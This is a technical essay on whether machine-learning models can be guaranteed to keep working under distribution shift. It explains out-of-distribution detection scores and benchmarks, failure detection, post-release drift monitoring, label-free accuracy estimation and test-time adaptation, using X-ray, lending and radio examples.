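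Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, argues that developers with little data can guarantee performance on new domains. The guarantee is a bound that includes the average distance between training and new domains, and Zheng accepts that nothing can be done about this term. Distances on the scale used range from 0 to about 0.83, and the bound becomes vacuous once the average exceeds 0.35. The small-sample claim is also doubtful, because Zheng multiplies the permitted deviation by the number of examples partway through a proof. This changes the statement being proved and makes the result look much tighter than it is.

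### What a provider can defend

A defensible assurance specifies a minimum performance X for shifts within a set S and comes with evidence that use will stay within S. For the X-ray model, it might specify a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 90% for adults X-rayed from the front on six named types of scanner, whatever the mix of ages and scanners.

To support X, the provider has to test each combination of age band and scanner and use the lower end of the confidence interval, not the estimate. With three age bands, there are 18 groups, and each needs enough ill patients to measure sensitivity. The provider can widen S by adding scanners, but it then needs more data and will probably have to lower X to match the worst new group. It can also narrow S to make X look impressive, but then few hospitals will qualify. A regulator can see what such a promise covers, but the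 promise doesn't settle how much remaining error the law tolerates.

Evidence for S comes partly from the inputs. Software can usually read the patient's age and the scanner type from the image file and reject cases the promise doesn't cover. Recognising an unfamiliar X-ray that meets all the stated conditions is harder, and there are theoretical limits on how well it can be done, too.

No check of the inputs can show that the labels still mean the same thing. Epic and the University of Michigan defined the onset of sepsis differently, so a guarantee for the sepsis model would have had to include the definition in S. Each hospital would then have had to confirm that it used that definition, or label some of its own cases to measure how much the difference affected the model's performance.

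## Can a system recognise inputs it was not built for?

A model does not have to read every unfamiliar X-ray correctly if the software can recognise such X-rays and pass them to a doctor. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks, and the system withholds its answer when the score is above a threshold. ISO/IEC accept this as a way to achieve robustness. If a system relies on handing over to an operator, their draft allows the tester to assess how well it detects when to do so.

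### How detectors score an input

From the features h of an input x, a classifier computes one raw number per class, called a logit. If z_k is the logit for class k, the probability the model gives to that class is:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the model's preferred answer:

unfamiliarity = 1 − max_k p_k

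These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give the preferred class a probability of 88%, and so do logits of 12 and 10. The energy score also takes account of their size:

energy = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The energy is about −2.1 in the first case and −12.1 in the second. Familiar inputs tend to produce large logits and therefore low energy, so the first input is more likely to be unfamiliar.

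Other scores use the features. The Mahalanobis distance compares h with the average features μ_k of each class and keeps the smallest result:

distance = min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features, which describes how much they vary in each direction. If the features typically vary by 1 in one direction and by 10 in another, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the distance in the first direction and only 0.25 in the second. The formula works best if each class forms a roughly elliptical cloud. Nearest-neighbour detection, which measures the distance from h to the m-th closest training example, doesn't need that assumption, but the system has to store the features of its training examples.

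The score can also come from a generative model, which learns without labels what the training inputs look like. The model estimates the probability density p(x) of an input x, and the detector flags inputs with a high −log p(x).

Outlier exposure changes the training itself. The developer collects examples of unfamiliar inputs and trains the network to spread its probability equally over all classes when it receives one. If L is the loss, u the equal split and α a weight, the objective is:

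minimise (average of L(f(x), y) over the training data) + α · (average of L(f(x′), u) over the outliers)

The developer can then use MSP or another score on the finished network.

### Measuring a detector

The usual measure is the AUROC, the same quantity as the pneumonia model's AUC. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%.

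The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a product uses only one. Researchers therefore also report the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, or FPR@95. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, then measure the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts. Some papers reverse the definition. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so its FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. A provider that quotes an FPR@95 has to say which version it means.

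Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 X-rays, of which 100 are OOD, and the detector accepts 95% of normal X-rays and flags 80% of OOD ones. It raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones (5% of the 9,900 normal X-rays), so only 80 of its 575 alarms, or about 14%, are correct.

This is the prevalence effect again, and a better detection rate would hardly help. Catching all 100 OOD X-rays would raise the share of correct alarms only to 17%. For half the alarms to be right at the original detection rate, the detector would have to flag no more than 0.8% of normal X-rays. Doctors who find that six alarms in seven are false may well start to ignore them. (A sudden rise in the number of alarms can still be useful as a sign that the whole stream of inputs has changed.)

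### New kinds of input and familiar kinds in changed form

Suppose an X-ray model chooses between pneumonia, a collapsed lung and a healthy chest. If an X-ray shows only a tumour, none of the three answers is right, and the system should flag the image. Researchers call this a semantic shift, because the input belongs to a class the model doesn't have. An X-ray of pneumonia from a new scanner is a covariate shift. The right answer is still one of the three, and the model may well give it.

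Flagging covariate shifts can mean discarding correct answers from the model. In the earlier example of a robustness test, the model was right in 84% of cases on the new scanner, while doctors working without the model were right in 82%. A detector that recognised the new scanner perfectly would send all of the scanner's X-rays to the doctors, which would lower accuracy by 2 percentage points and give the doctors more work.

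OpenOOD, the standard benchmark for image classifiers, deals mainly with semantic shift. Its first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), separated near-OOD pictures, which differ from the training data only in content, from far-OOD pictures, which also look clearly different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, the near group contains other objects and the far group includes handwritten digits and textures. Zhang and colleagues extended the benchmark to about 40 methods and to ImageNet, where they grouped the OOD datasets by how hard they were to detect. The table gives the AUROC of some of these methods as a percentage. ASH removes a network's weaker activations and rescales the others before scoring.

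| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | not tested | not tested |

No method was best on every test. ASH did very well on ImageNet and poorly on CIFAR-10, so a provider can't choose a detector based on its results on someone else's data. On near-OOD pictures for ImageNet, ASH was only about 2 points better than MSP, the simplest score. Outlier exposure helped mainly when the example outliers resembled the test ones. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure beat MSP by 8 points on near-OOD pictures but did slightly worse than nearest neighbours on far-OOD ones.

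Zhang and colleagues then added blurred pictures, drawings and newly collected photographs of familiar objects to the normal group, a test they call full-spectrum detection. Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 10 points for most methods, and from 76.0% to 60.8% for MSP. The detectors were often reacting to appearance, and a detector that does this would send every X-ray from the new scanner to a doctor.

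Data augmentation helped in both settings. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered versions of each picture, raised ASH's near-OOD score from 78.2% to 82.2% and slightly improved ordinary accuracy. The best near-OOD result in the full-spectrum test, 69.7%, also came from a network trained with AugMix. Some detectors are much slower than others, which matters for a system that has to respond quickly.

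### Why the best detector changes from model to model

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) looked for a pattern in how these rankings change. They compared 22 scores on two kinds of image classifier, a convolutional network trained from scratch and a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. They used four training datasets and several training methods, and sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training data, measured with CLIP. For each setting, they reported the scores that were statistically tied for first place.

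For the convolutional networks, the energy and largest-logit scores did best on near-OOD images, while the best scores on more distant images measured where features lie relative to class averages or decision boundaries. The transformers showed no clear pattern on near-OOD images. On more distant images, several of their best scores measured how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the directions in which training features usually vary.

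They connect this difference to neural collapse, the tendency of training to pull the features of each class towards a single point. The convolutional networks had collapsed much further than the transformers. Distance to a class average is a poor test of whether an input is familiar unless each class forms a tight cluster.

Collapse can be measured without OOD data, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used it to predict which detectors would suit a new model. They fitted a rule on one convolutional architecture and applied it to another. The rule produced a shortlist of about eight detectors, and the best of these came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest single detector used for every model. This comparison somewhat overstates the rule's usefulness, because a provider would still have to find out which of the eight was best. On fine-tuned transformers and a set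 of 47 ImageNet models, the shortlist was about as good as a random one of the same length. Providers therefore still need to compare detectors on their own model, using the kinds of unfamiliar inputs they expect.

### Do detectors answer the wrong questions?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no new score will solve the problem if it comes from a classifier trained only on familiar classes. A detector is supposed to tell whether an input comes from a different distribution. MSP and energy instead measure how unsure the model is about which of its known classes to choose, while Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data. These scores often give the right answer, but they can miss inputs from a different distribution and flag inputs from the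 familiar one.

A network's features can fail to distinguish new kinds of input from those it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features almost coincided. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

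Li and colleagues looked for the same fault in four ImageNet classifiers. For each, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and OOD pictures. A real detector never has the OOD features to learn from. The OOD pictures came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes), Textures, and iNaturalist (plants and animals). On the harder collections, even the oracle could not fully separate familiar pictures from OOD ones. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the same features. This claim is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

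Features also contain a lot of information that doesn't help detection. When the team kept only the combinations of features that worked best for a given OOD collection, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the selection that was best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Developers therefore can't tell which combinations to keep unless they know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

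Confidence is also an unreliable sign of whether an input is familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the model is uncertain which one to name even though the photographs are familiar. When the team used uncertainty to separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD pictures, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A network can also be confident about something it has never seen. A small network trained on cars and trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks, and ImageNet classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar objects.

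Across 14 networks and the three collections, detectors based on MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD pictures when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. At that rate, the detector in the hospital example would catch only about 34 of the 100 OOD X-rays, and 6% of the X-rays it flagged would be OOD.

### Attempts to repair the detectors

Larger models do better because they learn more features, some of which happen to separate new classes from old ones. The largest model compared was a version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data without labels. When set to accept 95% of pictures from the old classes, it still accepted 45% to 56% of ImageNet-OOD pictures, depending on the score, and even the oracle left an error of more than 5%. Some of the gains from pretraining come from overlap with the test data. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, were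 much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD pictures, which come from that same collection.

Hybrid scores combine confidence with feature distance, in the hope that each will detect inputs the other misses. Li and colleagues tested a simple sum of the two and a more elaborate method called ViM. Both improved results for many models on Textures, but neither was consistently better on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. A network computes its logits from its features, so if an image of a dog produces the features of a cat, it also produces the logits of a cat, and combining the two adds nothing.

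Ensembles and Bayesian methods are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which model is right given limited data. One version is to train several networks and check whether they disagree. But this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though new kinds of input remain just as possible. In one experiment, a simple Bayesian classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks became worse at detecting other objects when it was given more training data.

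Adding a class for "anything else" trains a model to recognise inputs outside its known classes, provided that the examples in the extra class resemble what will turn up later. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do so with hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure has the same weakness and can also undo other improvements in robustness. It improved detection on most collections of new classes, but accuracy on familiar objects in changed form fell by more than 10%, because the network had learned to make low-confidence predictions for a wide range of pictures.

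Generative models avoid the classifier, but p(x) is also an answer to a different question. If π is the share of OOD inputs, Bayes' rule gives the odds that x is one of them:

odds = π / (1 − π) · p_OOD(x) / p(x)

A model of the training data supplies only p(x). To compute the ratio, a detector also needs to know how likely x is among OOD inputs. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while a model that wrongly puts their centre far below 0 gives about 0.92. The correct model does worse because it assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although OOD inputs are almost never near −2. The wrong model assigns lower likelihoods to higher values, which are more likely to be OOD.

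The choice of what to count also matters. Suppose half the training pictures show dogs, split evenly among 1,000 breeds, and half show cats, split evenly among 10 breeds. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that estimates how common each breed is would make every dog look unusual, even though dogs are as common as cats. In tests with real pictures, a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, did reasonably well on the iNaturalist dataset but failed badly on the Textures dataset.

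The critique shows why a detector trained only on familiar data can't be expected to catch every unfamiliar input, but a detector may still be useful in a particular product. A provider mainly worried about staff uploading X-rays of hands to chest software can collect such X-rays and train the extra class on them. A rare lung disease that looks like pneumonia will be harder to detect, because the model may never have learned the features that would separate the two.

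### Can any algorithm learn to detect OOD inputs?

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that no algorithm can, in general, learn to detect OOD inputs without examples of them, a question Bayes' rule leaves open. The article extends *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, 2022), which won an outstanding paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Fang, Li and colleagues call detection learnable if some algorithm, given only familiar data, gets as close as desired to the best detector in its class as the data grow, whichever permitted OOD distribution occurs.

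One obstacle is that unfamiliar inputs can look like familiar ones. Suppose a faint shadow appears on 2% of healthy X-rays and on most X-rays of a disease the model doesn't cover. Whether the detector should flag shadows depends on how common the disease is, which can't be estimated from the training data, even if more healthy X-rays are added.

Detection can be impossible even when familiar and OOD inputs never overlap. A finite set of training examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be a familiar kind that hasn't come up yet or something new. Fang and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension, which makes a class of models learnable in ordinary supervised learning, isn't enough for OOD detection. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition only technically, since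 there are 256 to the power of 3,072 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

The results are more favourable if the developer restricts which distributions can occur. When the number of possible familiar distributions is finite, detection is learnable if and only if a single detector can perform almost optimally on both the familiar data and every OOD distribution that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design detectors for particular situations and not expect one to work everywhere.

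Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform. Uniform learnability requires some fixed number of examples to be enough in every situation the assumptions allow. The non-uniform version requires only that the algorithm always reach the desired accuracy eventually, even if nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need.

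Even the weaker definition doesn't help if we assume only that familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap. It does help if the two are always more than a known distance τ apart, because the system can then accept every input within τ of a training example and flag the rest, which is a form of nearest-neighbour detection. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the familiar inputs. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, a fixed number of examples is enough. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results when there is no minimum distance but the probability density changes smoothly.

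The number of examples needed can be enormous, however. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 10τ. In two dimensions, about 100 random examples are enough for the system to accept most familiar inputs, but in 20 dimensions, even 10²⁰ examples would cover less than 3% of the cube. Real features aren't spread so evenly, which may be why detectors work at all. But the guarantee depends on τ, and a provider can't measure the distance to a disease it has never seen. The distance between features can be close to zero, as it was for the dogs that the network confused with cats.

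### Text classifiers and language models

Confidence scores have also done badly on text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar text. Confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs based on image captions, which is no better than chance, and 83% to 88% of pairs based on questions about Wikipedia articles. But the caption task uses the same three answers as the training data, so it is a covariate shift. Accepting those pairs is a mistake only where the model gets them wrong.

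In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) studied new topics instead. One experiment used the language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned to sort posts from online discussion groups by topic, with posts about Mac hardware left out of its training. Detectors given only familiar posts recognised the new topic with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.60. A linear classifier trained with labels for both kinds of post reached 0.88. The model's responses contained much of the necessary information, but the detectors had no way to identify which part mattered. This result, from different data, supports the point that Li and colleagues made with their oracle.

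The gap was smaller on scanned office documents. With memos as the new class, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.94 and the classifier with labels reached 0.99.

The memo experiment also shows how easily a test of OOD detection can go wrong. At first, a detector based on small disturbances to the model had an AUROC of 0.33, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model's training documents had included memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar, but this was scored as an error. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the same detector scored 0.91. An auditor who sees an AUROC well below 0.5 should check the test data before blaming the detector.

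All of these models choose from a fixed list of answers. A chatbot has no such list, so it is much harder to say what would count as a new class. Most chatbots' training data is also secret, which adds to the difficulty.

### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

A hospital mostly wants to know which answers are wrong, and whether an X-ray came from another distribution is only a clue to that. Failure detection therefore ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong, whatever the reason. Selective prediction uses such a ranking to decide when to answer. With a confidence score g(x) and a threshold t, the system answers only if g(x) is at least t, and two figures describe the result:

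coverage = inputs answered / all inputs

selective risk = wrong answers given / inputs answered

Raising t lowers coverage and, if the ranking is any good, also lowers risk. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better.

Suppose a hospital has 900 X-rays from familiar scanners, on which the model is 90% accurate, and 100 from a new scanner, on which it is 84% accurate. Without a detector, the model makes 106 errors. A perfect OOD detector withholds the 100 answers for the new scanner and leaves 90 errors in 900 answers, so the error rate falls only from 10.6% to 10%. Suppose instead that a failure detector withholds 100 answers, half of which would have been wrong. That leaves 56 errors in 900 answers, or 6.2%. Even perfect OOD detection helps little here because 90 of the 106 errors occur on X-rays from familiar scanners.

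If the 100 unfamiliar X-rays instead showed a disease outside the model's classes, all 100 answers would be wrong. No other way of withholding 100 answers could then remove more errors than a perfect OOD detector.

Some of the earlier results look better when judged as failure detection. In the full-spectrum test, Zhang and colleagues counted every flag on a familiar object in changed form as a mistake. But the classifier was right on only 54% of the ordinary and changed pictures combined, compared with 76% of the ordinary ones alone, so many of those flags would have stopped a wrong answer. Similarly, a doctor may want to review an ambiguous X-ray that the model was unsure about, even if it came from a familiar scanner.

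Simple scores do well at identifying errors on familiar data. In tests by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, the best scores on both kinds of network were based on the output probabilities, and MSP was among them. They also cite a medical-imaging study in which no score beat MSP across all sources of failure. In another medical benchmark, on OOD detection, scores based on features did better, so the best method depends on whether the aim is to detect errors or OOD inputs. MSP needs no extra training, and a provider that shows doctors only a diagnosis could easily add it.

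However, the critique by Li and colleagues also applies to failure detection, because a model that confidently calls a dog a truck gives no sign of its error. Failure detection can also become less reliable under shift, as Sui and colleagues found when they gave corrupted images to vision-language models. A threshold that keeps errors below 5% of answers at the old hospital may therefore allow a much higher error rate at a new one.

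The main advantage of failure detection is that a hospital can check it. Doctors can label a sample of the answers the system gave and count how many were wrong. They should also include some withheld answers, to see how many correct ones the threshold blocks. Grading an OOD detector is harder because they would first have to agree on what makes an X-ray "different".

For the X-ray model, a provider could withhold diagnoses when the model's confidence is low and use a separate classifier to reject foreseeable wrong inputs, such as X-rays of hands. A disease that nobody anticipated could still get through if it looks enough like pneumonia, and then only a doctor who reads the X-ray independently is likely to notice.

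## Can a fall in performance be noticed and corrected after release?

A new scanner can make every X-ray slightly brighter without making any single one look unusual. Checking each X-ray on its own will miss the change, but comparing this month's X-rays with last year's may reveal it. Drift monitoring makes such comparisons after release, using the model's inputs, outputs or errors. If a monitor finds a problem, the provider can recalibrate the model, retrain it or let it adapt by itself. This raises the legal question of whether the result is still the product that passed the conformity assessment.

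### Have the data changed?

Most drift monitors use a two-sample test. It takes one sample from the old conditions and one from the new, and calculates how likely such a large difference would be if both came from the same distribution. For a single number, such as the patient's age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

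Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

F(z) is the share of patients whose value is at most z. If 80% of patients used to be under 60 and only 20% are now, the gap at age 60 is 0.6, and 30 patients from each period would normally be enough to detect it.

Shift is harder to detect in images, because they consist of thousands of numbers and tests on raw pixels lose much of their power. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of condensing small images before testing them. One is to compute 32 features per image and test each separately. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the monitor raises an alarm only if at least one test has a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.16%. Another is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones and check whether it beats guessing on images it has not seen. The best results came from comparing an ordinary classifier's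 outputs on old and new images. A provider already has such a classifier, trained on the old data.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) explains why a model's outputs are useful for detecting label shift. If a disease looks the same but becomes rarer, positive results become rarer too. The diagnostic test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flagged 260 of 1,000 patients in the clinic and 116 of 1,000 in the screening programme. A chi-squared test, which compares these counts with those expected if nothing had changed, gives a value of about 68, well above the threshold of 3.8 for significance at the 5% level.

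### Harmless alarms and missed failures

A statistically significant result shows that the data differ, but the model may work as well as before. With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter. If a service flags 10% of a million inputs one month and 10.1% of a million the next, the change is significant at the 5% level. Missing a harmful change is more dangerous. Concept shift, such as a broader definition of pneumonia, can go undetected because the model's inputs and outputs stay the same.

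Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, measured both kinds of error in simulations. Their model estimates how the surroundings distort a radio signal between a phone and a mast. They set each monitor to give 5% false alarms in one familiar environment and then changed the environment. In one place where the model still worked well, a monitor of the inputs raised an alarm 43% of the time. In another, where the model did very badly, it raised one only 13% of the time. Across all conditions, the alarm rates were:

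| What the monitor followed | Model's error at least 50% higher | Model's error at most 20% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 38% | 31% |
| The network's internal activations | 58% | 34% |
| Estimated error | 82% | 9% |

The third monitor was possible because phones regularly send pilot signals whose correct values the mast already has. The software hid some of these signals from the model and measured how well it could fill them in. A chest X-ray doesn't come with a known correct answer, so a hospital can't copy the method. The comparison does support the complaint in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that companies rely on drift in their input features even though it correlates only weakly with loss of performance.

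Even a good error estimate can mislead if it measures the wrong kind of error. Darabi and colleagues had the system choose between the model and a conventional method by comparing their estimated squared errors. In a test with abrupt changes, this reduced the squared error, but the receiver failed to decode 33% to 39% of data blocks, compared with 16% to 17% when it always used the conventional method. A provider should therefore monitor the same measure that its pass mark uses.

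After an alarm, doctors can find out whether a shift is harmful with fairly little labelling. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that most clearly belong to the new distribution and checking the model's answers against those labels. A few dozen X-rays might be enough to reveal a serious fault, but doctors can't use them to estimate the average error rate because they are the most unusual ones.

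### Following the error rate

If true labels keep arriving, the provider can track the error rate directly. But repeating an ordinary significance test every month makes a false alarm increasingly likely. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the monthly samples are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that stays valid however often the provider looks at it:

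1. Before release, use labelled test data to calculate an upper bound U on the model's original error rate.
2. After release, update a lower bound L_t on the average error rate so far whenever new labels arrive.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε, where ε is the increase that the provider tolerates.

The margin around L_t is wider than an ordinary confidence interval because the bound has to hold at every point in time at once. If the error rate never rises by more than ε, the test has at most a chosen probability δ, such as 5%, of ever raising an alarm. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including one that keeps changing. But the labelled cases have to be independent and representative, so a hospital that labels only its difficult cases will get too many alarms.

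In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas fed altered handwritten digits to a network and set ε at 10 points. Blur and scribbled lines did little harm, while moving the digit within the picture consistently set off the alarm. A person would arguably see moving the digit as the mildest of these changes, so looking at the new data is a poor way to judge how harmful a shift is. The test also works with a fixed limit, such as 80% accuracy, which would suit the minimum levels that AESIA expects providers to set.

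One weakness is that a long good record delays the alarm, because L_t concerns the average error rate since release. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for its first 1,000 patients and 20% from then on, and the provider tolerates 15%. The average passes 15% only after another 1,000 patients, and the alarm comes later still. The provider can instead start a fresh test at every step, but this will eventually cause false alarms. With δ at 1%, the average time to the first one is at least 100 steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that larger increases in error are detected sooner on average.

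### When the labels come a year late

Suppose a lender grants 1,000 loans a month and counts a loan as a default if the borrower falls seriously behind within 12 months. Normally 4% of borrowers default. In January the cost of living jumps, and the rate for new loans doubles to 8%. Applicants report the same incomes and debts as before, so the inputs look normal. The lender doesn't have complete labels for January's loans until the following January. By then it has granted 12,000 loans at the higher rate and can expect about 960 defaults from them instead of 480.

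Nearly all of the delay is the time borrowers take to default, so a better statistical test would hardly help. A single month's 1,000 loans are enough to measure a default rate of 8% to within about 1.7 percentage points, which would reveal the problem as soon as the first month's outcomes were complete. The lender can shorten the delay by tracking payments missed in the first three months, but then it has to assume that early missed payments predict defaults as they used to. That assumption fails if, for example, the government lets households postpone payments.

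### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed using the model's confidence as a substitute for labels. Suppose an X-ray model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 labelled X-rays from the old hospital. The provider looks for the confidence level t that exactly 100 of these X-rays fall below, say 70%. At the new hospital, 160 of 1,000 unlabelled X-rays fall below 70%, so the estimated error rate is 16%:

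estimated error rate = share of new inputs with confidence below t

The method, called average thresholded confidence, only requires that the number of X-rays below the threshold stay equal to the number the model gets wrong when the data change. They need not be the same X-rays. On natural variants of ImageNet, the best version's estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, and on satellite images from WILDS by about 2.7. But when the new pictures showed unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes, the estimates were off by 7 to 18 points. For a hospital, such a subtype might be a form of pneumonia missing from the training data.

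Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift, because the same unlabelled data can fit different error rates. Suppose the clinic's diagnostic test now flags 11.6% of patients instead of 26%. If this is label shift, sensitivity, specificity and accuracy all remain 90%. If it is covariate shift, with the test result as the input, patients who test positive still have a 69.2% chance of having the disease, and those who test negative still have a 97.3% chance of not having it. Accuracy is then 0.116 × 0.692 + 0.884 × 0.973, or about 94%.

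Such estimates are useful to a lender whose labels arrive late. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), from researchers at the bank J.P. Morgan, uses estimated errors in a sequential test and adjusts the test's threshold to allow for mistakes in the estimates. The test detected several kinds of shift in real datasets while keeping false alarms under control. But an estimator fitted to old repayments has no information about how borrowers respond to a new rise in the cost of living, which was the lender's problem.

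Labelling a few cases avoids this dependence on assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small number of true labels with labels that a second model supplies. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

estimated error = (error according to the second model, on unlabelled cases) + (true error − error according to the second model, on labelled cases)

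Suppose the second model estimates an error rate of 12% on 1,500 unlabelled X-rays. On 100 X-rays that doctors have labelled, it estimates 9%, but the true error rate is 14%. The second model is 5 percentage points too low on the labelled X-rays, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 5%, or 17%. With this correction, the false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the second model is, because a bad model only makes the estimate less precise.

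In an experiment with increasingly noisy pictures, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures per step. The average error passed the tolerated limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the true labels did so at about step 800. A method using only unlabelled pictures never raised an alarm. The combined method's delay was about a fifth shorter than that of the labels-only method, a modest gain. The team had accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, and reducing that chance would delay the alarms further.

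### Recalibration, retraining and backups

The cheapest repair leaves the model alone and changes how people read its output. If only the prevalence of a disease has changed, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds of disease = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

In the clinic, where 20% of patients were ill, a positive result meant a 69% chance of disease. In the screening programme, where 2% are ill, the prevalence odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.02. This lowers the odds of disease after a positive result from 2.25 to about 0.18, or a 16% chance. The provider can estimate the new prevalence r without labels, because the share of patients flagged is 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r). If 11.6% are flagged, r is 2%. But if fewer patients are flagged because a new scanner hides signs of disease, the same correction would lead doctors to trust positive results less when they should worry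 about the negative ones.

Retraining can correct more kinds of performance loss, but it needs labelled examples of the new conditions, and a retrained model may do worse under the old ones. The draft ISO/IEC standard therefore requires testers to assess a network that keeps learning against both the new and the previous data, and to keep the results. Because of underspecification, stress test results for the old version may also not hold for the new one.

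A system can also switch to a backup. In the radio simulations, switching to a conventional method usually took effect within one window of a change and lowered the average squared error by roughly 40% to 60% compared with using the model throughout. When the model kept adapting without labels or a backup, its squared error in the worst conditions was 25 to 45 times that of the better fixed method.

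### How TENT adapts a model

Test-time adaptation is attractive because it needs no labels and no pause in service. The best-known method is TENT, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tent*. It trains the model during use to make more confident predictions, and measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Probabilities of 70% and 30% have an entropy of 0.61, and 95% and 5% have an entropy of 0.20. Since confident predictions are more often right, lowering the entropy should usually move the model towards the right answers. For each batch of inputs, TENT works as follows:

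1. In each normalisation layer, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature over the batch, and replace the feature's value v with (v − μ)/σ.
2. Multiply the result by a scale γ and add an offset b.
3. Make the predictions and calculate their average entropy.
4. Adjust every γ and b slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy. The change takes effect from the next batch.

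The scales and offsets make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. Step 1 is useful even without the others. If a new scanner makes all X-rays brighter, subtracting the batch's mean removes much of the difference. But the subtraction can also remove signs of disease if nearly everyone in the batch is ill.

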